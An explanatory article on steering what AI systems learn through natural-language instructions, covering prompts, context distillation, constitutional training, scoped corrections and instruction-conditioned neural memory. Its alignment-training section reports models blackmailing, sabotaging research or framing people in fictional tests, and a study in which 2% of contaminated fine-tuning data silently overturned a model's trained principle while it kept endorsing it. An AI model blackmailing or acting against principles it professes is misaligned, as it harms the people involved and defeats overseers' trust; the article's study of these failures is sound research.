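# Controlling what an AI system learns through natural-language instruction

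## What is the difference between telling a model what to do and telling it what to learn?

Controlling learning through natural-language instruction means trying to state in ordinary words what an AI system should and should not learn from a body of data, so that the effect lasts after the words are gone. Such a statement is called a *learning instruction*. A prompt, the text that someone types to a chatbot, changes what an already trained system does only while the text is part of its input. The two are easy to confuse because both are plain sentences addressed to a machine. Telling them apart requires some idea of how a model learns.

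### How training changes a model

Most current AI systems are built on neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called *weights*. A large language model has billions of them, and they store everything the model has kept from its training. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

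Training adjusts the weights, and for that it needs a measure of error, the *loss*. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7; at one in fifty it is about 3.9. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. *Gradient descent* moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new examples:

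θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, L is the loss on the current examples, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. The formula has no term for specifying what the model should learn. If the examples contain several regularities that help with prediction, a step of gradient descent will tend to strengthen all of them, including the ones nobody cared about.

Developers begin with pre-training, which runs for weeks or months on an enormous collection of text and produces a *base model*. *Fine-tuning* is further training of that model on a smaller set of data. It uses the same procedure with smaller steps, usually a tenth to a hundredth of the size used in pre-training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). When developers fine-tune a model on pairs of prompts and good replies, they commonly leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss.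 The prompt still affects the model's predictions, but the model is trained only to predict the reply.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model learns from scores instead of examples of good replies. The model writes a response, a person or a program gives it a number, called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) shows that the gradient is the same as in ordinary training, such as fine-tuning, but with each response weighted by its reward. Human ratings are slow and costly to collect, so developers often train a second model on a sample of human judgements and use its scores instead. In either case, the reward is one number for the whole response and doesn't show which feature of the response earned it.

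Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive, and many of the experiments on learning instructions change only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, while the original ones stay fixed. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *BaLoRA* (2026) gives the formula. For a table of original weights θ₀, training learns two thin tables, θ_A and θ_B, and the model then uses

θ = θ₀ + θ_B θ_A

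If the original table has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. Two thin tables of rank 8 hold 64,000, or 0.4% as many. The table θ_B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect before training. After training, a developer can add the product of the two tables to the original weights, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

None of this happens when someone uses a chatbot, so the weights are the same at the end of a conversation as at the start. The text of the conversation sits in the *context window*, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, likens in its documentation to a working memory and distinguishes from training data. Anthropic's user tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives a limit of a million tokens for the company's current flagship models and explains that every turn of a conversation sends the whole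 window through the model again. This is why a chatbot can refer back to something from ten minutes ago.

### Two places for an instruction

*Output control* changes what a model produces by changing its input. Write x for the question or task, I for the instruction and y for the answer. The model draws its answer from a distribution that the weights determine:

y ~ p_θ(y | I, x)

When an instruction c tells a model what to do, the model answers from p_θ(y | x, c). The instruction is part of the input, so it must be supplied at every use. Without it, the model answers from p_θ(y | x), as if the instruction had never been written.

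Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) isolated this kind of control in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* by holding the weights, the task and the rule for picking tokens constant and varying only the prompt. In one experiment, three small open models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the prompt stressed support in one condition and contradiction in another. In other experiments, the prompt asked for evidence first or presented a question as a comparison. The wording changed the models' judgements and the evidence they picked out, but it did not change the models themselves, because their weights were fixed.

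*Learning control* changes what lasting difference a body of data makes. Write D for the data and U for the *update rule*, the procedure that turns a model's present state and new data into its next state:

θ′ = U(θ, I, D), and afterwards y ~ p_θ′(y | x)

The instruction appears only in the update, and afterwards the model receives x alone. Ordinary training can be written in the same notation without the instruction, as θ′ = U(θ, D). Developers then have to express their intentions by choosing examples, a loss or a reward.

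The lasting state need not be the weights. Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026), in *Tell Me What To Learn*, work with a *neural memory*, a store of vectors (lists of numbers) that a model writes when it reads a document and consults when it answers. Their version of the rule is

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, I_t, D_t)

where M_t is the memory after the document numbered t. Each document arrives with its own instruction, and the model answers later questions from the memory. Earlier neural memories come out as the special case in which the instruction never varies: the designers settled once what counted as worth storing, usually whatever helps to predict the text, and users had no say in it. A *generalized neural memory*, in the terms of Bennett and colleagues, is one that takes the instruction as an input.

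### Old calls and new protocols

Bennett and colleagues illustrate the need with a medical practice that wants an AI agent to support patients after operations. The practice has years of transcripts of calls between nurses and patients. Its doctors want the agent to learn from these transcripts when to pass a case to a human and when to answer on its own. But the nurses also followed protocols that are now out of date, and the agent should not learn the old doses. The practice also has internal protocol documents, which staff update regularly. The agent should learn the current facts on procedures and billing from these documents, but not their heavily technical tone.

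Suppose that in one of the old calls, a patient reports a fever on the third day. The nurse recommends a dose that no doctor would recommend now, then transfers the call to the surgeon. Next-token loss counts the words about the dose and the words about the transfer in the same way, so a model trained on the transcript gets better at predicting both.

In general, no update rule, however sophisticated, can work out from the transcripts alone which lesson matters. Suppose a historian of medicine wants a model to learn from the same transcripts what doses the practice used to prescribe, and has no interest in when the nurses called a surgeon. A rule of the form U(θ, D) returns the same model to the doctors and to the historian, so it must fail at least one of them. The two cases differ in what somebody wants, and the transcripts do not contain that information. A system might guess well, for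 example by noticing the dates on the calls and inferring that the doses are stale. But it would then have supplied a learning instruction of its own, and the historian would still be badly served.

The doctors could also delete every line of the data that contains a dose. This is probably sensible for doses, and it works because they are in separate words that can be removed. Tone is harder to remove from a protocol document because the sentences that give the current facts are also the ones with the stiff phrasing, so somebody would have to rewrite the document. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from images in which deletion is just as awkward. A system that learns to sort films by genre from their plots and posters may come to rely on the poster's colours or lettering, because those tend to go with genre in the training set. The labels are correct, but a model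 that uses colour can fit them about as well as one that uses the plot.

### Three tests

Many techniques let a person steer a system in words, with effects that seem to last, but they don't necessarily control what the system learns. Three tests that follow from the definitions can show whether a given technique does.

To test whether an instruction controlled what a model learned, someone must question the model after the update, without the instruction in the context window. If the effect disappears, the technique only controlled the model's output, however long the effect had seemed to last.

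Training on the same data with a different instruction must produce a different learner. U(θ, I₁, D) and U(θ, I₂, D) should behave differently, and the difference should match the difference in wording, because two training runs on identical data also differ a little by chance. Bennett and colleagues assigned instructions to documents at random, so that a system could not do well by reading the document and ignoring the instruction.

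Material the model is told to ignore must leave its behaviour the same as before the update. For the clinic, checking this means asking about doses as well as about fevers and surgeons, and confirming that the answers on doses have not changed. Any shift toward the excluded content is *leakage*. One measure Bennett and colleagues use is the share of questions on excluded matters that the model answers as it would have with no memory at all.

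A learner that learns nothing would pass this last test perfectly, so the test has to be paired with questions on the material that the model *should* have learned. Passing it also doesn't ensure that the model is safe. If the clinic's model had already learned the outdated dose in pre-training, it would go on giving that dose even if it fully obeyed its instruction, because an instruction not to learn something from these documents is different from an instruction not to believe it.

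### Familiar techniques under the tests

A *system prompt* is text that a developer places before every conversation. To users, its effect looks like a permanent trait of the product because the software inserts the text each time. It fails the first test because deleting the text removes the trait. The other two tests hardly apply, since there is no update to examine.

*Retrieval* comes closer to learning. The system keeps a collection of documents, looks up the passages that seem relevant to a question and copies them into the context window. The collection persists, so adding the clinic's transcripts to it has a lasting effect on the answers. But the transcripts are stored whole, so an instruction to disregard the doses has to be in the context window whenever a retrieved passage contains one, and the model has to obey it with the dose still visible. Bennett and colleagues tested systems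 by giving them documents full of deliberately false facts along with an instruction to learn only one category. A retrieval system built on Llama3-8B, a small open model, kept to its original answer on 29% of the questions about facts it should have ignored.

Written notes do better, and they are harder to classify. Anthropic's memory tool for developers lets Claude create, update and delete files that persist between conversations. In Anthropic's tutorial, a user states a preference on a Tuesday, the model writes it down, and on Thursday the software puts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message. Such notes usually record what a user said. Bennett and colleagues instead had Llama3-8B write notes under a learning instruction. The model went through the document fact by fact, marked each fact to keep, drop or refuse to discuss, and then wrote a note with the permitted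 content. The system stored the note and discarded the document and the instruction.

With the notes in place of the documents, and the same kind of retrieval, the figure of 29% rose to 85%. Accuracy on the facts that the model was supposed to learn fell from 73% to 61%, so the notes bought some of their restraint by losing things. (In an early version only 69% of the facts that the experimenters later asked about had made it into the notes at all. The fact-by-fact checklist raised that to 92%.)

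By the three tests this is learning control, with a text file as the lasting state. The learning instruction is absent at use, a different instruction gives a different note, and most of the excluded material stays out. But when the instruction was to refuse certain questions or adopt a document's formatting, it only moved into the note, as a rule the model had to obey each time it answered. This worked tolerably for refusals, but the notes scored zero on formats. A note can also hold only what someone can write down, which includes "The dose is now 5 mg" but may not include a nurse's sense, spread over years of transcripts, of when a call has turned serious.

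*Instruction tuning* causes more confusion than any of these, because its name contains the word "instruction" and it does change the weights. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2022) described an early form of it in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*. They collected 61 language tasks with 193,000 worked examples, along with the instructions that researchers had written for the workers who produced each task's data. They trained models on some of the tasks and tested them on others. BART, an earlier language model, did 19% better on the unseen tasks with the instructions than without them. Training on more tasks produced a visible improvement only in models that received instructions.

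Mishra and colleagues write the goal as M(I_t, x) = y: given the instruction for task t and an input x, the model M should return the right output y. This is output control again, and the training is meant to improve it. The instructions are all about the task, and the training set contains no sentence about what the model should learn from it. One instruction, for writing questions about how long events last, has a field headed "things to avoid" that rules out questions whose answer the text states outright. This field constrains what the model writes, though it could be mistaken for a learning instruction. After training, the model still needs a new instruction for each new task, so the method fails the first test by design.

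Fine-tuning doesn't compute the loss on the prompts in the training set, but the prompts still affect the model's predictions and therefore the gradient. Training on the same replies with different prompts produces different weights. *Inoculation prompting* relies on this effect by adding a request for an unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaving it out when the model is used.

FiLoRA, the method of Chung and colleagues, comes closest to the line from the other side, because its instructions act on weights and still do not control learning. It divides an adapter into groups, each meant for one kind of evidence: the meaning of a scene, its visual appearance, its sound, its background. A small network turns the instruction into one number between 0 and 1 for each group, a gate. With W for the original weights, ΔW_g for the adapter group g and g_g(I) for its gate, the model computes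 its prediction with

W′ = W + Σ g_g(I) ΔW_g

An instruction to ignore appearance should lower the gate for appearance, and the model should then judge a film by its plot. To teach the system this, Chung and colleagues paired instructions that favour shortcuts with labels based on those shortcuts, and paired the other instructions with the true labels.

They then measured how much a small change to a gate shifts the prediction. Under instructions to focus on core evidence, the sensitivity was 0.184 for the core groups and 0.071 for the shortcut groups. Under instructions to ignore core evidence, it was 0.069 for the core groups and 0.153 for the shortcut groups. The training would produce some of this almost by construction, and sensitivity to a gate marked "appearance" is indirect evidence about sensitivity to appearance. But the contrast between core and shortcut nearly vanished when Chung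 and colleagues assigned the groups at random. And when they removed shortcut features from the inputs, FiLoRA's predictions changed less than those of a fully fine-tuned model, a plain LoRA adapter or a model with only a prompt. So the instruction does seem to affect which evidence the model relies on, which an ordinary prompt can't guarantee.

FiLoRA's effect is temporary. Chung and colleagues present the method as control at the time of use, without retraining. W′ exists only for the current prediction, and the next instruction sets the gates again. FiLoRA is therefore output control, though it works inside the model, and it fails the first test as a system prompt does. Chung and colleagues do not try to make the effect permanent, but the formula would allow it. Because the gates depend only on the instruction's text, a developer could compute them once, add the gated groups into the original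 weights as with any LoRA adapter, and discard the instruction. The instruction would then have determined which parts of the adapter's training the model keeps.

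## What happens when an instruction is first turned into training data?

Folding FiLoRA's gates into the weights would be an unusual way to make an instruction's effect last. The usual way is to leave the update rule alone and use the instruction to make the training data. Somebody states in words what the model should learn, a program or another model turns the statement into labels, examples or rankings, and then training proceeds as it would on any other data. In the notation used so far,

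D_I = G(I, D), and then θ′ = U(θ, D_I)

Here G is whatever turns the instruction I and the raw material D into a training set. The update rule U receives the training set but never the instruction. Most of the innovation in these methods has been in G, which was a hand-written grammar in 2018 and is now usually a large language model. In some recent systems, the learner writes its own training data.

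### Explanations turned into labels

An annotator who labels a sentence "yes" or "no" understands much more about it than the single bit the label records. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (2018), Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues also asked annotators for their reasons. In one task, annotators read a news sentence with two highlighted names and decided whether it suggested that the two people were married. One reason was that the phrase "her husband" came within three words of the second name.

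A parser with 200 rule templates turned each reason into small programs called *labelling functions*, which take a sentence and return 1 for yes, −1 for no or 0 for neither. The parser could produce several functions from one reason, without trying to pick the correct reading. If an annotator wrote that "his wife" came right before a name, one function might check immediately before the name and another to the right of it. Filters then removed functions that gave the wrong answer on the sentence the annotator had been explaining, labelled every sentence the same way or duplicated another function. In the marriage task, 30 explanations produced 156 functions, of which only 10% were correct readings. Filtering left 19, of which 84% were correct.

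The surviving functions voted on about 22,000 unlabelled sentences. They often disagreed, so a statistical model estimated each function's reliability from its pattern of agreement with the others and combined the votes into a probability for each sentence. An ordinary classifier then trained on these probabilities.

The marriage classifier scored 50.1 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses, with 30 explanations, compared with 15.5 with 30 plain labels and 41.8 with 3,000. Collecting 30 explanations took only about as long as collecting 60 labels, so explanations saved a lot of time. They saved less in a task about proteins, where 30 explanations did roughly as well as 150 labels and clearly worse than 1,000.

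Accurate parsing mattered very little. When Hancock and colleagues substituted a perfect parser, simulated by hand, the average score over three tasks rose from 46.6 to 46.8. One reason is that the annotators' rules were often not the best available. One annotator explained a label by saying that "husband" occurred right before the first name. A function that implemented this rule faithfully was accurate 13.6% of the time, while one that looked before the second name was accurate 66.2% of the time.

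*Teach me how to Label* (2021) used a text-to-text language model to write labelling functions. Once language models could follow instructions well, developers no longer needed these functions, because a model could write the training examples itself.

### Context distillation

*Context distillation* trains a model to behave without a prompt as it already behaves with one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced the method because a prompt takes up room in the context window and uses computation every time the model runs.

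Fine-tuning the model on the text of the prompt would not have the same effect. Suppose the clinic's doctors write, "If a patient reports a fever after an operation, tell them to call the surgeon." A model fine-tuned on this sentence gets better at producing similar sentences, but the doctors want it to follow the instruction. A single prompt is also a tiny data set, and it's hard to train on so little without damaging the model's other abilities.

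Context distillation uses two copies of the model instead. The teacher sees the instruction and the question, and the student sees only the question. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives the objective in a form equivalent to

L(θ) = E_x [ KL( p_θ₀(y | I, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) ) ]

The teacher's weights θ₀ stay fixed, and E_x is an average over questions. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

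KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

It is zero only when the two are identical.

Suppose a patient writes, "It's day three and my temperature is 38.5. What should I do?" With the doctors' instruction in its context, the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a reply that starts with "Call" and 0.1 to one that starts with "Take". Without the instruction, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04. At 0.9 and 0.1, it is zero, and the instruction is redundant for this question.

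The example has only two possible replies, but the sum normally runs over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows nearly 10⁴⁷ answers of ten tokens. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common shortcut, in which the teacher writes its most probable answer and the student trains on it as if a person had written it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) kept more of the teacher's information. For each token, it stored the 50 highest probabilities from a model with 52 billion parameters and combined the remaining probability into a 51st category.

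The teacher and student can differ in more than the instruction. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the teacher works through a problem on a scratch pad, a program extracts the final answer, and the student learns to give that answer directly. The prompt must still be left out of the student's training input. *P^2O* (2026), which uses helper prompts to train models on mathematical reasoning, also tested keeping the helper prompt in the training input. The model came to rely on the prompt and failed to transfer the reasoning to problems without it.

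Anthropic has used the same idea in its safety training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. They then generated many similar situations and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had resisted. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%. Next, they added instructions to the system prompt while the model was writing the transcripts, and removed the instructions before training. The most successful instructions described an assistant that opposes deception, admits uncertainty and leaves final decisions to humans. Training on the transcripts written with those instructions lowered the rate to about 3%.

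The model resists temptation every time in both sets of transcripts, so its actions can't explain the difference. The transcripts written under instructions contained more explicit reasoning about ethics, and Kutasov and colleagues credit that reasoning for the improvement. This is plausible, though changing the prompt also changes many other things about a response. The improvement was also partly limited to situations like those in the transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included situations of this kind, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

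### Constitutions and specifications

The doctors' instruction covered one situation. *Constitutional AI* (2022) applied the approach to a list of principles, its "constitution", and used them to produce training data in two stages.

In the critique stage, a model trained to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model then receives one of the principles, criticises its answer against that principle and writes a revision. The revisions then serve as fine-tuning data. In the preference stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt, and a model judges which one fits a principle better. A preference model is trained on these judgements and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

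People wrote the principles but did not label any answers for harmlessness. Crowdworkers rated the model trained on AI labels as good as, or better than, one trained with human judgements of harm. The method depends on a model's ability to recognise harm, which improved with size and step-by-step reasoning. *Constitutional AI* predicted from this trend that models with more than 52 billion parameters would rival preference models trained on human feedback.

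The preference stage turns a principle into a choice between two answers, and then into a single number, so the model can be trained without being shown the principle. Later methods instead use a constitution to guide the weight update itself. More recently, laboratories have tried training models on the text of a constitution, or on many documents about it, hoping the models will learn the principles as well as the behaviour.

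Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) for its mainline, general-access models. To teach it to a model, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude invent about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divide them into several thousand subtypes. Claude then wrote documents of each subtype that discussed the constitution or were consistent with it, and a fresh copy of Claude reviewed and rewrote each draft. A model trained on more than 300 million tokens of these documents, including fictional stories, blackmailed people in 25% of tests, down from over 60%. The best mixture of documents, which gave more weight to stories about admirable AI systems, reduced the rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

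The constitution was also used to improve example conversations in which users faced ethical dilemmas and wanted advice, much as in the critique stage of 2022. Claude drafted a response, then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced the rate of misbehaviour in the tests to about 1%, compared with 19% without the final rewrite.

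In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. But models trained this way answered questions about what Claude believes differently from questions about what "you" believe, and this difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn a lot about a character called Claude without fully applying it to itself.

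OpenAI got much weaker results from a related experiment. Its March 2026 paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, describes three versions of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. During *midtraining*, which falls between pre-training and the later stages, one version trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems make good choices, another on the same number in which they make bad choices, and the third on neither. All three then went through the same training in reasoning, with no safety training.

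On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. On more varied conversational tests, the models trained on good and bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three were indistinguishable on average. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make misbehaviour more salient to the model, so that it learns good conduct faster in reinforcement learning.

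The two laboratories' results don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments differed in several ways. The OpenAI documents were fictional scenarios, whereas many of Anthropic's discussed a specification in detail. Anthropic also followed its documents with ordinary chat training and sometimes with harmlessness training. It's hard to say which of these differences mattered.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran a more controlled comparison in an invented world where a model acts as a dispatcher who assigns trading runs to ships' crews. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who obey a Charter, which gives each run to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year and has no rule about cost. Other models trained on documents about dispatchers who hire the cheapest crew. Both groups then received identical fine-tuning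 on 8,192 examples in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the Charter's choice was later not the cheapest, the Charter models still followed the Charter 90% of the time, while the other group chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

This is the closest that instruction-as-data comes to a full learning instruction, because the fine-tuning examples were the same and the earlier documents determined which of two lessons the model learned. The effect was fragile. The Charter documents came to 190 million tokens, but when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the Charter, the Charter models' rate of following it fell from 90% to 13%. The opposite substitution cut the profit models' preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

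An ordinary conversation would not have revealed the change, because the altered model discussed and endorsed the Charter about as often as the unaltered one. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task, and the Charter documents had much less influence on the model's choices. Some of those models reasoned in writing before answering, and they sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew.

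Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in a simple setting, and they acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods. Still, a real training set could easily have two contaminated examples in every hundred.

Training in good behaviour doesn't require the text of a specification. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training, and say that the gains held up under adversarial pressure. In that approach, natural-language instruction affects training earlier, when someone decides which traits to reward.

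### One correction and its scope

Many users will tell an assistant something like "Be more concise when emailing my boss Jared," which should change only emails to Jared. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method designed to make such a correction permanent without applying it to other tasks, called Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO).

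GPT-4, an OpenAI model, first lists categories of request in which the correction might matter. It then writes two kinds of prompt within those categories: *in-scope* prompts, where the correction applies, and *near-scope* prompts, which are similar but where it doesn't apply. For the email to Jared, an in-scope prompt might be "Email Jared to ask if he wants the sales report as a PDF." A near-scope prompt might be "Email our new client a full explanation of the delay." The *out-of-scope* prompts, such as a question about the Haitian revolution, come from an existing collection and are unrelated to the correction.

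The model under correction, a small open model called Mistral-7B, answers all of these prompts as it normally would. For the in-scope prompts, it then revises its answer to follow the correction. Each email to Jared therefore exists in two versions, the original y⁻ and a shorter y⁺, and training should favour the second. For the other prompts, the original answer is the target. The total loss is

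L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope)

L_SFT is the ordinary next-token loss on the model's own earlier answers, which holds its behaviour in place. L_DPO comes from *direct preference optimisation*, a way of training on ranked pairs without a separate reward model:

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log π_θ(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π_θ(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π₀ is the original model, π_θ is the model in training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the short email gains probability relative to the long one.

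Stephan and colleagues also worked out where this loss leads if training runs to its theoretical optimum. With π₊ for the model as it behaves when revising an answer under the correction, the result is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · ( π₊(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )^(1/β)

If β is 1, the optimum is π₊, so the model learns to behave without the correction as it does with it, as in context distillation. Smaller values exaggerate the correction's effect. C3PO uses 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. If the correction makes a short email twice as likely, the optimum multiplies that email's weight by 1,024. Real training stops well before this optimum, but the formula shows that a preference loss can push a model further than the instruction did.

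The researchers tested 100 corrections, half written by themselves and half by GPT-4. The in-scope score measures how much better the model follows the correction than before, with a maximum of 1. The other score is the average size of any change on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, so lower is better. The overall score gives equal weight to following the correction and leaving other behaviour unchanged.

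| Method | Follows the correction in scope | Changes behaviour elsewhere | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Context distillation | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Same, with examples of unchanged behaviour | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Preference training on in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
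| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

In the first row, the model overgeneralised even though the prompt explicitly told it to apply the correction only where it was relevant, so overgeneralisation is a problem for output control too. C3PO somewhat reduced obedience to the correction in scope and removed most of the unwanted change elsewhere. Raising λ₂ above 0.1, which puts more weight on the near-scope prompts, barely reduced the remaining spillover and sharply reduced obedience.

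A model might also be able to handle multiple corrections. Stephan and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of 20 corrections and added the adapters together in pairs, with almost no loss. This result is encouraging, but it covers only ten pairs, and a person who uses an assistant for a year might issue hundreds of corrections, some of which would conflict.

The larger difficulty is that one sentence rarely specifies everything it applies to. The user didn't say, for example, whether to be concise in a text message to Jared, or in an email to the whole team with Jared copied in. In C3PO, GPT-4 decides such cases when it writes the near-scope prompts, and the model learns GPT-4's decisions. The test prompts came from the same categories as the training prompts, and GPT-4 graded most of the results. The scores therefore measure how well the model learned GPT-4's interpretation of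 the scope, which may differ from the user's.

Later experiments ran into the opposite error, in which models generalize too little from their training. In one experiment, Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents about all seven clauses of the Charter in the invented trading world, but gave fine-tuning examples for only five. The model followed those five almost perfectly, but so did a model trained without the Charter documents. On the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In a similar test with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of the rules made models less likely to use the rest.

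### What the learner takes from the data

Turning an instruction into data doesn't always solve the problem of the doctors and the historian. The 8,192 ambiguous crew assignments could have come from someone who wanted a model to follow the Charter or from someone who wanted it to hire the cheapest crew. The two instructions differ, but G(I₁, D) equals G(I₂, D), so the difference is lost before training starts.

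Few real data sets are this ambiguous, but most are ambiguous to some degree. The revised emails to Jared are all shorter than the originals, and many are probably blunter too. If bluntness helps to predict them, training will strengthen it, although the user asked only for brevity. The same thing happened in 2018 in a task about chemicals that cause diseases. The classifier of Hancock and colleagues gave some of its highest weights to the phrases "could produce a" and "support diagnosis of", although no annotator had used any of those words in an explanation. The phrases were useful there, and over three tasks the classifier scored 4.3 points higher on average than the labelling functions alone. But training would have picked up a misleading phrase in the same way if it correlated with the labels.

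Better data can separate two lessons, but only if a person or a model has noticed that they might be confused. C3PO's near-scope prompts do this for emails to other people, and adding blunt, wordy emails could separate bluntness from length. For an instruction to determine what the system learns in cases nobody thought of, it would have to be an input to the update rule itself.

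## Can a learner take an instruction about what to learn as an input?

The generalized neural memory (GNM) of Bennett and colleagues has an update rule that takes the instruction as an input. Such a rule would be very hard to write by hand, so they trained one, using thousands of documents for which they knew what a learner that followed the instruction would answer afterwards. This is a form of *meta-learning*, training that changes how a system will learn later.

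### How GNM learns to follow a learning instruction

GNM starts from MemoryLLM, an earlier neural memory built on Llama-3. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has a vector that represents it in its context. When MemoryLLM reads a document, it saves 256 of these vectors at each layer. When it later receives a question, it places saved vectors in front of the question's vectors, so the model can use them as it would use earlier text. The memory has a fixed size, so new vectors overwrite randomly chosen old ones.

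GNM keeps this design and puts the instruction in front of the document. In the rule M_t = U(M_{t−1}, I_t, D_t), U is therefore a single pass of the language model over the instruction I_t and the document D_t. The extra text does little by itself, and training has to make it matter. For a sequence of T documents, the loss is

L_seq = Σ_{t=1…T} Σ_{(q,y) ∈ Q_t} ℓ( y, p_θ(· | q, M_t) )

Q_t is a set of questions q, with their correct answers y, that the model is given after document t, and ℓ is the usual next-token loss on the answer.

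The instruction determines which answers are used as the correct ones in this loss. Suppose a document states that Angola is in Antarctica and that Honda created the Nintendo e-Reader. If the instruction is to learn only facts about continents, the learner should afterwards answer "Antarctica" and "Nintendo". If the instruction is to learn only facts about companies, it should answer "Africa" and "Honda".

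Training ran in episodes of four documents. After each document, the loss covered questions about it and about earlier ones, which encouraged the model to keep its older memories. The gradient runs from the error in an answer, through the stored vectors, to the pass that wrote them, but only for the latest document. If the model has lost a fact from the first document by the fourth, the error can change how it reads its memory or writes the fourth document to memory, but not how it wrote the first. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes.

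### Learning some altered facts and ignoring others

The first benchmark uses CounterFACT, an existing collection of 21,918 factual statements paired with deliberately false answers. Bennett and colleagues sorted the facts into 16 categories and made documents of three to eight facts each. Because the answers are false, a model that gives one has almost certainly taken it from the document. Each test instruction given to GNM targeted one of four categories, including continents and religion, that had been kept out of training.

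*Accuracy* is the share of facts to be learned for which the model gives the document's false answer. *Selectivity* is the share of facts to be ignored for which it still gives the original answer. *Specificity* measures side effects on related facts that the document doesn't mention: a model that has learned that Angola is in Antarctica should still place Kenya in Africa. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which for GNM is

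3 / (1/95.8 + 1/77.4 + 1/81.1) = 84.1

Qwen3-14B, a larger and newer open model, received the documents and instructions in its context window. Its score was

3 / (1/97.4 + 1/2.7 + 1/62.2) = 7.6

Qwen3-14B would have scored 54 with an ordinary average. The harmonic mean is more appropriate here because a system that learns everything hasn't followed the instruction. Qwen3-14B learned slightly more of the wanted facts than GNM did, but it gave the original answer for less than 3% of the facts it should have ignored, even though its prompt included worked examples of how to ignore a fact.

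| System | Accuracy | Selectivity | Specificity | Harmonic mean | Adopts new format | Refusals (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 95.8 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 84.1 | 67.4 | 93.2 |
| MemoryLLM without GNM's training | 81.8 | 19.2 | 75.2 | 38.7 | 0 | below 1 |
| Llama3-8B, documents in context | 76.4 | 22.0 | 73.9 | 41.6 | 0 | 32.5 |
| Same, fine-tuned on GNM's training data | 79.1 | 51.5 | 80.1 | 67.3 | 4.4 | 89.8 |
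| Llama3-8B, its own notes in context | 70.0 | 84.7 | 70.6 | 74.5 | 0 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, documents in context | 97.4 | 2.7 | 62.2 | 7.6 | 0 | 74.9 |

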